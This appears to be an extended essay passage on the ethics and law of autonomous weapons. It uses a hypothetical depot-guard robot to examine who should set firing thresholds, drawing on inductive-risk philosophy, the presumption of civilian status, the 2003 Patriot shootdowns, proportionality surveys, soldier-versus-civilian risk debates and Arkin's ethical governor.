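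Rudner had foreseen this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.17 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.17, and so has already judged the evidence good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also conceded that his account did not resemble science as people know it, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them.

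### When the machine acts

Jeffrey's reply depends on somebody else making the decision. While the radio link holds, the robot could show the operator the figure 0.17 and wait for her answer. When the link fails, the robot must either fire or hold fire on its own. Similarly, the skater in Jeffrey's own example may be 80 percent sure that the ice on a frozen lake will hold her, but she cannot choose to fall in only part way if it breaks.

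Another critic, the philosopher Isaac Levi, objected that Rudner confused deciding what to believe with deciding how to act, and that only the second requires value judgements. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen defends both Jeffrey and Levi and argues that Douglas has not refuted them. Jeffrey and Levi may well be right about science. But shooting at a car is an action, so by Levi's own distinction the robot's threshold requires a value judgement, and both sides of the debate agree on this.

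Part of Jeffrey's proposal still works as a way to divide the design. Engineers can build a detector that produces a probability and a separate component that compares it with a threshold. Someone outside the team then specifies how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. This gives the conditional version of the separation claim what it needs, as long as an outsider really does make that judgment.

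The detector's probability estimates and the firing threshold do not automatically stay separate. Yamin and colleagues asked small language models for a probability, then presented the same evidence again with a penalty assigned to each error. The models gave different probabilities the second time, and they often chose actions that did not follow from the probabilities they gave. Training made them considerably more consistent. If the robot's software had the same fault, a commander who doubled the penalty assigned to a wrongful attack might change the detector's estimates as well as the threshold, and could not predict how cautious the robot would become.

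Douglas's objection to Jeffrey is harder to solve through engineering. She argues that scientists take inductive risks long before they report a result, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret it, and that the people who use the result never see those choices. Something similar can happen at the depot, where people train the detector by labeling thousands of thermal pictures. Some show a man carrying a long object that could be a rifle or a rake. If the labelers are told to mark doubtful cases as armed, the detector will report higher probabilities that farmers are armed, and a commander who sees only the final number cannot tell that this has happened.

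The engineers could avoid doubtful labels by photographing volunteers whose roles they know. They could also check the probabilities against events, by seeing whether about 17 of every 100 vehicles rated at 0.17 prove hostile. But volunteers can only guess how real raiders will behave, and when only 2 vehicles in 1,000 are hostile, a check against real attacks could take years. Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, adds that testers cannot test every condition an autonomous system may meet in the field. The enemy will also change tactics after learning what the detector looks for.

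The probability is therefore itself uncertain. If the true number of hostile vehicles could be anything from 0.5 to 8 in every 1,000, the probability that an alarm is real could be from 0.05 to 0.44. Jeffrey noted that many statisticians thought no number was justified in such cases. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no estimate of how likely each possibility is. If the robot applied this rule directly to the choice at the gate, it would shoot at every vehicle if a missed bomb is worse than a wrongful attack, and at none if a wrongful attack is worse. Jeffrey called the rule extreme pessimism. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but said that nobody had explained when. An army that does not know how common attacks are must decide how pessimistic to be, and whose safety to be pessimistic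 about.

### The legal rule on doubt

Under the law of armed conflict, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian (Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt*). Article 50 sets no numerical threshold for doubt, so the design team cannot copy one into the specification.

Read literally, the rule would set the threshold at 1, or complete certainty, and no army could ever fire because there is always some doubt. According to an article in Lawfare, no authority or scholar currently takes that view. The article suggests that an attacker who goes ahead despite too much doubt is not acting in good faith, but it does not specify how much doubt is too much.

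The United States has changed its position on the rule. In its 2015 law of war manual, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. A Lieber Institute commentary on later amendments quotes the Pentagon's concern that such a presumption might demand an unrealistic degree of certainty. The Pentagon also warned that fighters might exploit the rule by mixing with civilians. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, commanders must now presume that people and objects, including cars, are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The manual gives no number for how strong that indication must be.

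Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that it is a mistake to treat the required certainty as a single threshold, partly because armies do not choose targets that way. If they are right, a specification that used one number for every occasion and every kind of target would misrepresent the law, even if the number were sensible.

The rule still excludes some settings. A robot that fires whenever *p* exceeds 0.14 will shoot at vehicles that are five times as likely to be harmless as hostile, which is hard to reconcile with any presumption in their favour. A presumption should at least mean holding fire when the two possibilities are equally likely. That rules out the last row of the table, whatever the officer's reasons for choosing it. But the driver who keeps coming after the flare is hostile with a probability of 0.78, and the rule doesn't determine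 whether to fire at him, so someone must still choose between 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99.

The law also leaves some doubt about what the detector should look for. In a 2019 paper for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, Maya Brehm says that when a machine does the targeting, detecting a gun would not be enough to reverse the presumption, even together with the person's clothes, gestures and location. Lawyers disagree about when a civilian takes a direct enough part in the fighting to lose protection. If they cannot agree whether a villager who carries ammunition for the raiders is a lawful target, engineers cannot label his picture without taking a side.

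Brehm also warns against making a weapon acceptable by clearing people out of its way, because anyone who remains may then have to prove they are not a target. The flare at the gate carries some of this risk, because it makes a driver who does not understand it, or whose brakes are failing, look more like an attacker.

An army could specify in its own orders how sure the robot must be, but that threshold would reflect the army's aims. Conroy (2024) told a Red Cross conference in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* that even "predictable enough" probably has no objective meaning, because decision-makers will interpret it according to their military objectives.

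### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews using the Patriot air and missile defense system shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three people. Official inquiries describe in unusual detail how such errors happen, especially in the first case.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery began to track it. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

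Some of the causes were choices that reduced the risk of a missile destroying the battery but raised the risk of the battery shooting down a friendly aircraft. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because its programmers had based them on the many types available around the world. The army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board of inquiry concluded that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

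Other causes were plain failures. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and no warning light alerted the aircrew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal. Its crew also had a poor picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. Fixing these failures would have made the Tornado safer without putting the battery in more danger, so nobody would have had to weigh one group's lives against the other's.

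The broad criteria are harder to classify. The board wanted them based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. If the intelligence was right, narrower criteria would have prevented false alarms with almost no loss of protection, but if it was wrong, a missile of an unexpected type could have killed the crew. The right setting depended partly on the fact of which missiles Iraq had and partly on how much risk the crew should run if the intelligence was wrong.

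*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement. This is a difficulty for Lucas's idea that a robot is safe and reliable if it does what its makers programmed and obeys the law and its orders. The Patriot computer applied its criteria as written and the crew obeyed their rules, but those criteria and rules helped cause the deaths.

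On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The military released its findings more than twenty months later, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). Two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but that the published summary did not explain why the batteries had made this mistake. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot tell how far the settings were to blame.

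The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reviewed Patriot's overall record. In thirty days, the system engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. As at the depot gate, even a small rate of false alarms is dangerous when enemies are so rare. Patriot operated largely automatically, which the board thought necessary under heavy missile attack but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control. The board also judged the missile defence a substantial success because none of the attacking missiles killed anyone or caused any damage to coalition forces, though nobody knows whether slower procedures would have let one through.

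The same record can look excellent or terrible depending on whether mistakes are measured against observations or firings. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, or no more than about one fatal mistake per million observations. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, counts only the eleven occasions on which American units fired. Two of those, or 18 percent, were mistakes. The Tornado was the only target that American crews fired on as an anti-radiation missile, so every engagement in that category was an error. Patriot could therefore have met a limit on mistakes per observation even though its commanders found its record unacceptable.

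Hawley also found that the army had missed chances to prevent the deaths. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and training did not prepare crews for it. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that poor results in exercises had never led anyone to fix the main identification system. Officials had left a known weakness in place, and the inquiries do not suggest that they had compared the two kinds of error and decided to accept more dead pilots. People with very different views about the war could have agreed that doing so was wrong.

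### Recent misidentifications

Armed forces still mistake their own aircraft for enemy missiles. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Both crew members ejected safely. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also describes a near miss with another aircraft and attributes both events to many problems, some of them systemic. The Navy released its findings a year later, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

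In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s, and again no one died. According to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), both governments acknowledged friendly fire but days later had still not explained the cause. Some reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet and others a Patriot battery. Until investigators establish whether a machine or a person misidentified the jets, the incident is weak evidence about automatic target recognition.

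A list of shootdowns does not give an error rate, and even a measured rate for aircraft would be a poor guide to the error rate at the depot. Friendly military aircraft carry equipment that identifies them, and they can follow agreed routes. A farmer on the road at dusk has no such equipment, so whether the robot shoots him depends more on how its software classifies his hoe and on the confidence threshold someone chose for firing.

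## Weighing civilians, soldiers and the mission

EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* explains that the rule of proportionality covers harm that occurs in the course of an attack on a military objective. The rule therefore applies to people like the bus passengers, whom the robot endangers when it shoots back at the gunmen, but not to the farmer it mistakes for a raider.

The rule is the standard example of weighing unlike things because it compares lives with something like the defence of a depot. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal, the ICTY, thought the extreme cases were easy. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. The committee wrote that most cases are harder because the comparison is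 often "between unlike quantities and values". It thought that "a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander" were unlikely to give military advantage and civilian injury the same relative values, and that commanders from different countries would sometimes disagree too.

The committee proposed using the values of a "reasonable military commander". This gives courts a standard, but it also favours one side of the disagreement the committee had just described, since the committee could have chosen a reasonable lawyer or villager instead.

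It also left open how far commanders must endanger their own forces to spare civilians, a question NATO had faced. For part of the campaign, its aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet, where Yugoslav air defences could not reach them but crews might be unable to verify a target by eye. On 14 April 1999, crews flying at about that height attacked vehicles near Djakovica, believing they carried Serbian forces. Refugees were travelling in the area, and some 70 to 75 people died. The committee found nothing inherently unlawful in flying above the reach of air defences. It thought modern equipment had let NATO tell military targets from civilian ones in the vast majority of cases, but did not say how many civilian lives saved would have justified the risk of flying lower.

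### Estimates and casualty limits

Armies have procedures so that officers do not have to weigh every attack from scratch. The American method for estimating collateral damage, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in a 2012 instruction, has five levels. Planners first check the target and look for homes, schools and other civilian buildings within reach of the weapon's effects. If there are any, they see whether another weapon, fuze or angle of attack would keep the effects away from them. They do not estimate how many civilians the attack would kill or injure until the fifth level.

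Suppose the raiders keep ammunition next to a workshop, and the blast from a bomb would reach 400 square metres of the workshop floor. Planners assume one person for every 20 square metres by day and one for every 400 by night, and expect the blast to kill or injure half of them:

- By day: 400 / 20 × 0.5 = 10 casualties
- By night: 400 / 400 × 0.5 = 0.5 casualties

If the ammunition will still be there after dark, the planners can attack at night and spare nearly everyone without deciding what a worker's life is worth. Much of the procedure consists of finding improvements like this one, which helps keep contested values out of the work. According to the 2012 instruction, however, the method leaves out people whose presence planners cannot predict, such as pedestrians and the occupants of passing cars. These people make up most of the civilians on the road beside the depot.

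Commanders can then set a casualty limit, a number of expected civilian deaths above which someone more senior must approve the attack. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all.

A limit of this kind determines who weighs civilian deaths against military advantage, much as the risk matrix determines which official may accept a hazard. It does not define what is excessive. Killing five people to destroy one parked motorcycle could be unlawful even though five is far below 30, and a strike above the limit could be lawful if the military advantage were great enough.

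Armies have also raised and lowered these limits by large amounts. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, an Israeli order let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier fighting in Gaza, officers could seldom risk ten or more. Israel's leaders may have expected more from each strike, or they may have given civilian lives less weight, and an outsider cannot tell which from the number alone.

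ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, adopted reforms to protect civilians. *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, in War on the Rocks, reports that by 2012 these had cut the number of civilians ISAF killed by 69 percent while also protecting its troops. The article credits leadership, training and better data, and argues that if sparing civilians had got more American troops killed, there should have been a sustained rise in their deaths. The figure is weak evidence that the reforms caused the drop, because the article's author helped to recommend them and much else about the war changed in those years. Still, it gives some reason to think that armies can often protect civilians better before they have to put soldiers in more danger.

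### How much danger soldiers should accept

Beyond that point, somebody has to bear the danger. Asa Kasher, a philosopher at Tel Aviv University, and Amos Yadlin, a general who later headed Israeli military intelligence, published a doctrine in 2005 for fighting terrorists who operate among civilians. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer criticized the doctrine in 2009, after Israel's Operation Cast Lead in Gaza, objecting to the idea that the safety of "our" soldiers comes before the safety of "their" civilians.

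Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books that they had never held this without qualification. They wrote that a state with effective control of a territory is responsible for everyone who lives there, citizen or not, and should act as police do, treating no collateral damage as legitimate. Outside such territory, an army must still try to reduce harm to civilians, and Israel had made more than 150,000 warning calls during the operation. But these efforts could burden the army without putting soldiers in further danger.

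Kasher and Yadlin's main argument concerns what a state owes a conscript. A soldier is a citizen in uniform, and the state must be able to justify to her why it sends her into danger. They think defending other citizens is a justification, but that the state has no adequate answer if she asks why she should run an additional risk to protect the terrorists' neighbours in a place the state does not control. In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (2016), they add that soldiers already face dangers those neighbours do not, such as mines and deliberate enemy fire, and that civilians can usually leave after a warning.

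Margalit and Walzer answer that an attacking army never has effective control of the ground it is attacking, or it would not need to attack. If soldiers must take risks for civilians while recapturing an Israeli kibbutz from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, they must do so on other battlefields. The civilians' citizenship is morally irrelevant when soldiers impose a risk on them. Warnings are not enough, because some people are too old or sick to leave, or have nowhere to go. The army must find out whether civilians have left, which is usually dangerous.

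In a later exchange with Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues, the two philosophers accept that a state owes its own citizens health care and much else that it does not owe foreigners, so their view does not require treating everyone alike. Luban (2011) similarly argues in *Risk Taking and Force Protection* that soldiers may take extra risks for their own civilians but owe enemy civilians the same minimum.

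Walzer's own rule is that soldiers should accept "some risk" to reduce civilian deaths, as long as it does not endanger the mission. Kasher and Yadlin find this useless as an order because, if each commander decides what "some" means, the danger a soldier faces will depend on her commander's personal values. They want one clear principle for everybody. A safety engineer would also find the rule useless, because no tester can check a robot against "some risk".

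Kasher and Yadlin instead distinguish "justified" from "excessive" risk, which is no easier to test. Walzer (2016) offers an interpretation that would make the distinction precise. A justified risk is one the military mission requires, and the additional risk that soldiers must take for civilians' sake is zero. Kasher and Yadlin reject the label "zero risk" because ground combat is always dangerous, but Walzer's claim is only about additional risk. They do say that soldiers need not accept risk for civilians beyond what the mission requires, so his reading seems right on this point.

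A specification could at least include the figure zero, whereas Margalit and Walzer's side offers no figure. The philosopher Jeff McMahan notes that even people who agree that soldiers must accept greater risk for civilians disagree about where that duty stops.

How much the two sides disagree about the depot depends partly on who controls the road. If the army polices the village and can enforce its orders there, Kasher and Yadlin's own doctrine requires it to protect the villagers much as it would its own citizens, so the two sides agree on a good deal. If the army controls only the ground inside the fence, the two sides disagree about whether a sentry should walk out to look at an unidentified person.

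### When the robot takes the risk

No sentry has to walk out if the robot can go. It can drive towards the figure, shine a light and wait to see what he does. If he is a raider, he shoots at a machine, and the state owes a machine no justification for putting it at risk. Kasher and Yadlin's strongest argument therefore gives no reason to fire early merely to save the robot, and both they and Walzer could require the robot to wait.

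But thirty soldiers are asleep behind it. Suppose there are 20 raids in ten years, and waiting raises the chance that raiders disable the robot from 5 to 15 percent in each raid. Whenever they disable it, they kill half a soldier on average before the others can respond. The expected number of additional deaths from waiting is:

20 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 1

So soldiers still face danger when the robot is used, but later and less often. An official may overlook this danger because nobody is standing at the fence.

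The army can also put a second robot behind the first, an option it did not have with sentries. If that reduces the average loss after the first robot fails from half a soldier to a twentieth, waiting loses an average of 0.1 soldiers' lives instead of one. The villagers get their warning and the soldiers are nearly as safe, at the taxpayer's expense. A country with plenty of robots therefore has little excuse for setting them to fire quickly. But if an army has only one robot for six depots, it must again weigh the soldiers' safety against the villagers', and also decide which depot gets the robot.

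It is also unclear how the law should count the robot's survival. Kasher and Yadlin include soldiers' safety in the military advantage of an attack, so an attack that protects more soldiers may justify more civilian harm. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, devoted a session of an expert meeting to whether soldiers' safety is relevant to this judgment. If it is, an army could argue that saving the robot is an advantage because soldiers depend on it. But it should not then count the soldiers' safety a second time, because apart from its price and the stores it guards, the robot's survival matters only for the people it protects.

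### How far experts agree

Lawyers and officers often say that proportionality is hard to judge but that people learn to judge it through experience. In *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) tested this claim by questioning 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

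Each person read about two attacks in a war between states, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base. The descriptions said that no less harmful method would achieve the same result. Respondents who thought the target legitimate could permit the attack only if no civilians were at risk, permit it almost regardless of how many civilians would die, name the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept, or say that they had no reasoned answer. The researchers randomly assigned some people to see the attacks in a different order, some to read about a past attack instead of a future one, and some to learn first that 30 civilians would die.

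The table gives the answers of those who named a number. Half of each group's answers fell within the range shown:

| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half | Air base: median | Air base: middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

Even within the middle half of answers, some academics would accept ten times as many deaths at the headquarters as others. Philosophers and lawyers gave similar answers, so their field did not explain the spread. Combat experience made no real difference among officers either. But Americans in both expert groups tended to permit more deaths than those from other countries, and to disagree more among themselves. The middle half of American officers' answers about the headquarters covered a range more than five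 times their median, while for academics from other countries the range was slightly larger than the median.

The experts did understand the rule. They mostly avoided the two extreme answers, and on average they permitted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, whereas the public drew no statistically significant distinction. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the study, concludes that experts grasp the principle in the abstract but do not reach reasonable agreement when they apply it. Sulitzeanu-Kenan explains in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that military value has to be multiplied by some coefficient to give a number of permitted deaths, and "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

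The brief descriptions probably exaggerate the problem, because an officer planning a real attack would have estimates, maps and a lawyer. The answers were also partly unstable. Mentioning an irrelevant figure of 30 deaths affected the answers of the academics and the public, but had no detectable effect on those of the officers.

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024), an earlier experiment, found a similar pattern when it asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings, in which a state kills a particular suspected terrorist. Their judgements responded to the relevant facts but also correlated with their ideology.

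Two colleagues who commented on the 2019 report drew different lessons from it. Amichai Cohen, a law professor, thinks people who look for a correct number misunderstand the rule. He thinks it protects civilians mainly by making commanders gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. He says that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of breaking the rule, the accused had also failed to take all precautions. His view fits the separation claim quite well, because a specification can require a warning, a recording of each shot and an investigation after each death, and a tester can check all of them.

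It doesn't remove the weighing altogether, because somebody still has to decide how long the warning should last.

Mordechai Kremnitzer, another law professor, would keep the weighing and try to make it less vague. He suggests that officials ask how many deaths among their own civilians they would consider acceptable if an enemy attacked for a similar advantage. He also recommends expressing military advantage, as far as possible, as lives saved on either side, because lives are easier to compare with other lives. That would help at the depot, where the robot's main purpose is to keep soldiers alive, but less with a bridge that matters because holding it may win a province.

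### What the public would accept

The public is also divided over whether to put soldiers or civilians first. *Inconstant Care* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2023) used survey experiments in the United States, Britain and Israel to study whether people would rather protect their own country's soldiers or foreign civilians. It tested three explanations: self-interest, nationalism, and beliefs about whether soldiers had consented to risk their lives. Nationalism and beliefs about consent explained differences between individuals. Israelis were significantly more likely than Americans or Britons to put their soldiers first, and were also more nationalistic and less inclined to think that soldiers had consented.

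Israel conscripts most of its soldiers, so the belief about consent is reasonable. A letter to The New York Review of Books argued during the 2009 dispute that death is an occupational risk for professionals but not for conscripts. If consent matters this much, an army that replaced volunteers with conscripts at the depot would have a reason to lower the robot's threshold for firing. The villagers would then face more danger because of a foreign country's recruitment law, and it is hard to see why they should accept that. Kasher and Yadlin don't rely on conscription alone, since they think a state must also justify the risks it imposes on volunteers.

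The Israeli public's answers can be consistent with those of the Israeli officers, who tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. The officers were judging attacks on a headquarters and an air base, and did not have to weigh civilian lives against those of their own troops. Someone can be strict about how many civilians may die for a military target and still refuse to send a conscript into danger to reduce that number.

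American opinion is similarly mixed. According to *Not Just a War Theory*, most Americans would risk some American soldiers' deaths to prevent a larger number of foreign civilian deaths, but they are heavily biased towards protecting the soldiers. *Attitudes Toward the Use of Force*, an experiment with 3,000 US citizens, varied the cause of a war and the features of individual attacks. Respondents preferred attacks on military targets to attacks on civilian ones, in line with the law.

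*Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (PsyPost, 2026) reports on newer studies in which people on the political left and right differed over how many civilian deaths were acceptable, mainly because they differed in their concern for harm to individuals, not because of group loyalty. The gap persisted even in a study run in late 2023, as the Israel-Hamas war broke out.

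These surveys make it hard to claim that one particular balance between soldiers and villagers is a shared value that the design team can adopt. But survey results can't establish what an army ought to do, and none of these surveys included the foreign civilians.

### Disagreement and incommensurability

These results are compatible with lives and military advantage having a common measure. Two officers who believe that everything at stake in a war can be measured in lives, and who agree on how to do it, will still name very different numbers if one thinks that destroying the headquarters will shorten the war by a month and the other by a day. Kremnitzer lists such differing estimates among the causes of the disagreement, along with the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral intuitions about killing civilians.

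People can also measure harms on the same scale but weight them differently. One academic might count an enemy civilian's death the same as a soldier's, and another might count it as five times as bad. Each can do the arithmetic, so the values are commensurable for both, but their results will differ.

Agreement would not have proved that the values are commensurable either. If every officer had learned at staff college that 30 was the limit for a headquarters, they would all have written 30, and their agreement would reflect only what the college taught. The surveys did not test for incommensurability, which would require studying how individuals rank options, for example with small improvements of the kind Chang describes.

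Incommensurability matters less to the separation claim than it may seem, though, because people can contest a value choice whether or not the goods share a unit. The surveys show that informed people disagree, and the effects of ideology, nationalism and beliefs about consent suggest that they disagree partly because of their values. In a better experiment, researchers would tell participants how many soldiers the attack would save, to remove disputes about the facts, and measure the disagreement that remained.

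### Two specifications for the depot robot

The facts can be fixed in the same way for the depot. Suppose an army plans to put the robot at 100 similar depots for ten years, and two draft specifications differ only in the score a figure must reach before the gun may fire, which is 0.95 in one and 0.90 in the other. With the old camera and a required score of 0.95, the robot shoots at 2 in 1,000 harmless visitors and misses 15 in 100 raiders. At 0.90, it shoots at 6 in 1,000 harmless visitors and misses 5 in 100 raiders.

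Each depot expects 40 harmless visitors at the fence and 60 raiders over the ten years. If every wrongful shot kills, and one missed raider in twenty kills a soldier, the expected deaths across all 100 depots are:

| Score needed to fire | Villagers killed | Soldiers killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8 | 45 | 53 |
| 0.90 | 24 | 15 | 39 |

Choosing 0.90 over 0.95 saves 30 soldiers and kills 16 more villagers. The break-even ratio is 30 / 16, or about 1.9, so someone who counts every death the same will prefer 0.90, and someone who thinks a villager's death is at least twice as bad as a soldier's will prefer 0.95.

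A lawyer could defend either draft. Proportionality applies only indirectly, because these villagers die through mistakes and not as a side effect of attacks on raiders. The more relevant duty is to do everything feasible to verify the target. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign called that duty high but not absolute, and said precautions that fail in a small number of cases are not necessarily inadequate. An opponent of 0.90 could argue that the stricter setting is feasible because the army only has to change a number. The army would answer that a setting that triples its soldiers' deaths is not feasible in the legal sense. The committee also held that lawful attacks do not become a crime just because their harm accumulates, so a court that examined each shooting separately might never consider the difference between 8 and 24.

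The moral theories disagree here too. With thirty soldiers at each depot, the stricter setting raises each soldier's annual risk of death by about one in 1,000. Margalit and Walzer could call that "some risk" and require soldiers to accept it. Kasher and Yadlin think it is too much to make soldiers take risks to separate terrorists from their neighbours in territory the state does not control, which favours 0.90. But they are writing about places where the army has given thorough warnings and most people have left, whereas the villagers beside the depot still live there and use the road every day.

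The new camera, set at 0.95, would reduce the expected deaths to 4 villagers and 15 soldiers, which is at least as good as both drafts for everyone. If the army can afford it at only some of the depots, it still has to choose between the drafts at the others.

The officials who make that choice could apply Kremnitzer's question about reversed roles by asking which score they would want an enemy's robot to use beside a road in their own country. If they would insist on 0.95 for that robot but approve 0.90 for their own robot abroad, they are giving foreign villagers less protection than their own villagers. Kasher and Yadlin would defend some difference of this kind as part of a state's special duty to its citizens, and Margalit and Walzer would reject it.

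## Leaving the value choices to commanders and operators

Engineers could build a robot that accepts a required score of either 0.95 or 0.90 and let the depot's commander choose the setting. They could also have the robot refer doubtful cases to the operator. Either arrangement would suit a defender of the conditional version of the separation claim, because the design team would build the machinery and leave the value choices to people with authority.

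### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, after whom Lucas named his test, built an early system of this kind with colleagues at Georgia Tech and demonstrated it in 2009 on a simulated armed drone. The "ethical governor" takes its name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and works in five steps:

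1. It turns sensor readings and map data into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". A target counts as identified only if the software's certainty exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. It checks a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks a list of obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If none applies, it also blocks the attack.
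4. A damage estimator takes the most effective weapon on board and looks for the release position that would do the least harm to people and buildings.
5. It compares this harm with a permitted limit. If the harm is too great, it tries the next most effective weapon, and if no weapon will do, it blocks the attack.

The limit depends on how people have rated the military necessity of destroying the target:

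| Military necessity | Most collateral damage permitted |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin's team described these values as purely hypothetical.

In one test the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

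Somebody had to decide how much the convoy mattered and accept harm to the people in the taxi as within the permitted damage. Commanders could make those decisions, set the certainty threshold, and write the lists of prohibitions and obligations. But the program also contains value choices that no commander makes. To find the least harmful position, the estimator has to assign relative weights to dead civilians, dead soldiers and damaged buildings. The search order is another value choice. The program starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first acceptable result, so it will drop a bomb that is within the limit even if a missile with a smaller chance of success would have spared the taxi. Starting with the least destructive weapon would produce different attacks from the same table.

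### Whether moral judgement can be written as rules

The governor depends on people being able to write down what the robot should do. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Jay Strawser doubt that this is possible. John Danaher, a philosopher and legal scholar, sets out their argument on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2015). They argue that a robot could exercise moral judgement only if people could reduce it to a list of principles, and that robots can't exercise moral judgement because people can't reduce it in this way.

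Purves and his colleagues draw on John McDowell, who held that applying a moral code mechanically will seem wrong in some cases, however carefully the code is written. Jonathan Dancy goes further, arguing that moral judgement always responds to the particular case and that general principles play no part in it. Other philosophers accept principles but think that people need judgement to apply them. At the depot, the team might write that the gun may fire at anyone who crosses the fence at night after a warning. Someone then points out that a deaf villager might climb over after a goat. The team adds an exception for people with empty hands, but someone else points out that this doesn't cover a father carrying an injured child.

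Danaher replies that a programmer need not write the principles down. Machine learning can extract patterns from a large set of sample cases, and engineers might one day copy the workings of a human brain. Language models have made this reply stronger since 2015, because they can discuss moral cases without having been given a rule for them. But a specification for a robot that learns from examples still requires moral judgement, because somebody has to supply agreed answers to the cases used to test whether it has learned well.

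Another reply looks only at results. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time, and a robot with no moral judgement that does so 5 percent of the time. Purves and his colleagues concede that machines may make fewer mistakes about the facts and in carrying out decisions. But they argue that just war theory requires fighters to act for the right reasons, which a machine cannot do. They allow that a large enough improvement in results could outweigh this objection.

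Lucas would say that he never asked the robot for moral judgement. The people who write its rules must then make that judgement, and McDowell's point applies to them too, because they can't foresee every visitor. But they can restrict the robot to cases where simple rules work well, for example by letting it fire only at someone who is already shooting. The argument is therefore strongest against robots with broad permission to attack.

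A mathematical argument supports a similar conclusion. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) imagine a suspected saboteur who delivers software for a railway switch. A robot must release her if the software can never send a train towards workers on the track, and detain her if it can. The robot may read all the code, and the right choice is clear in either case, but no algorithm can choose correctly for every program she might deliver.

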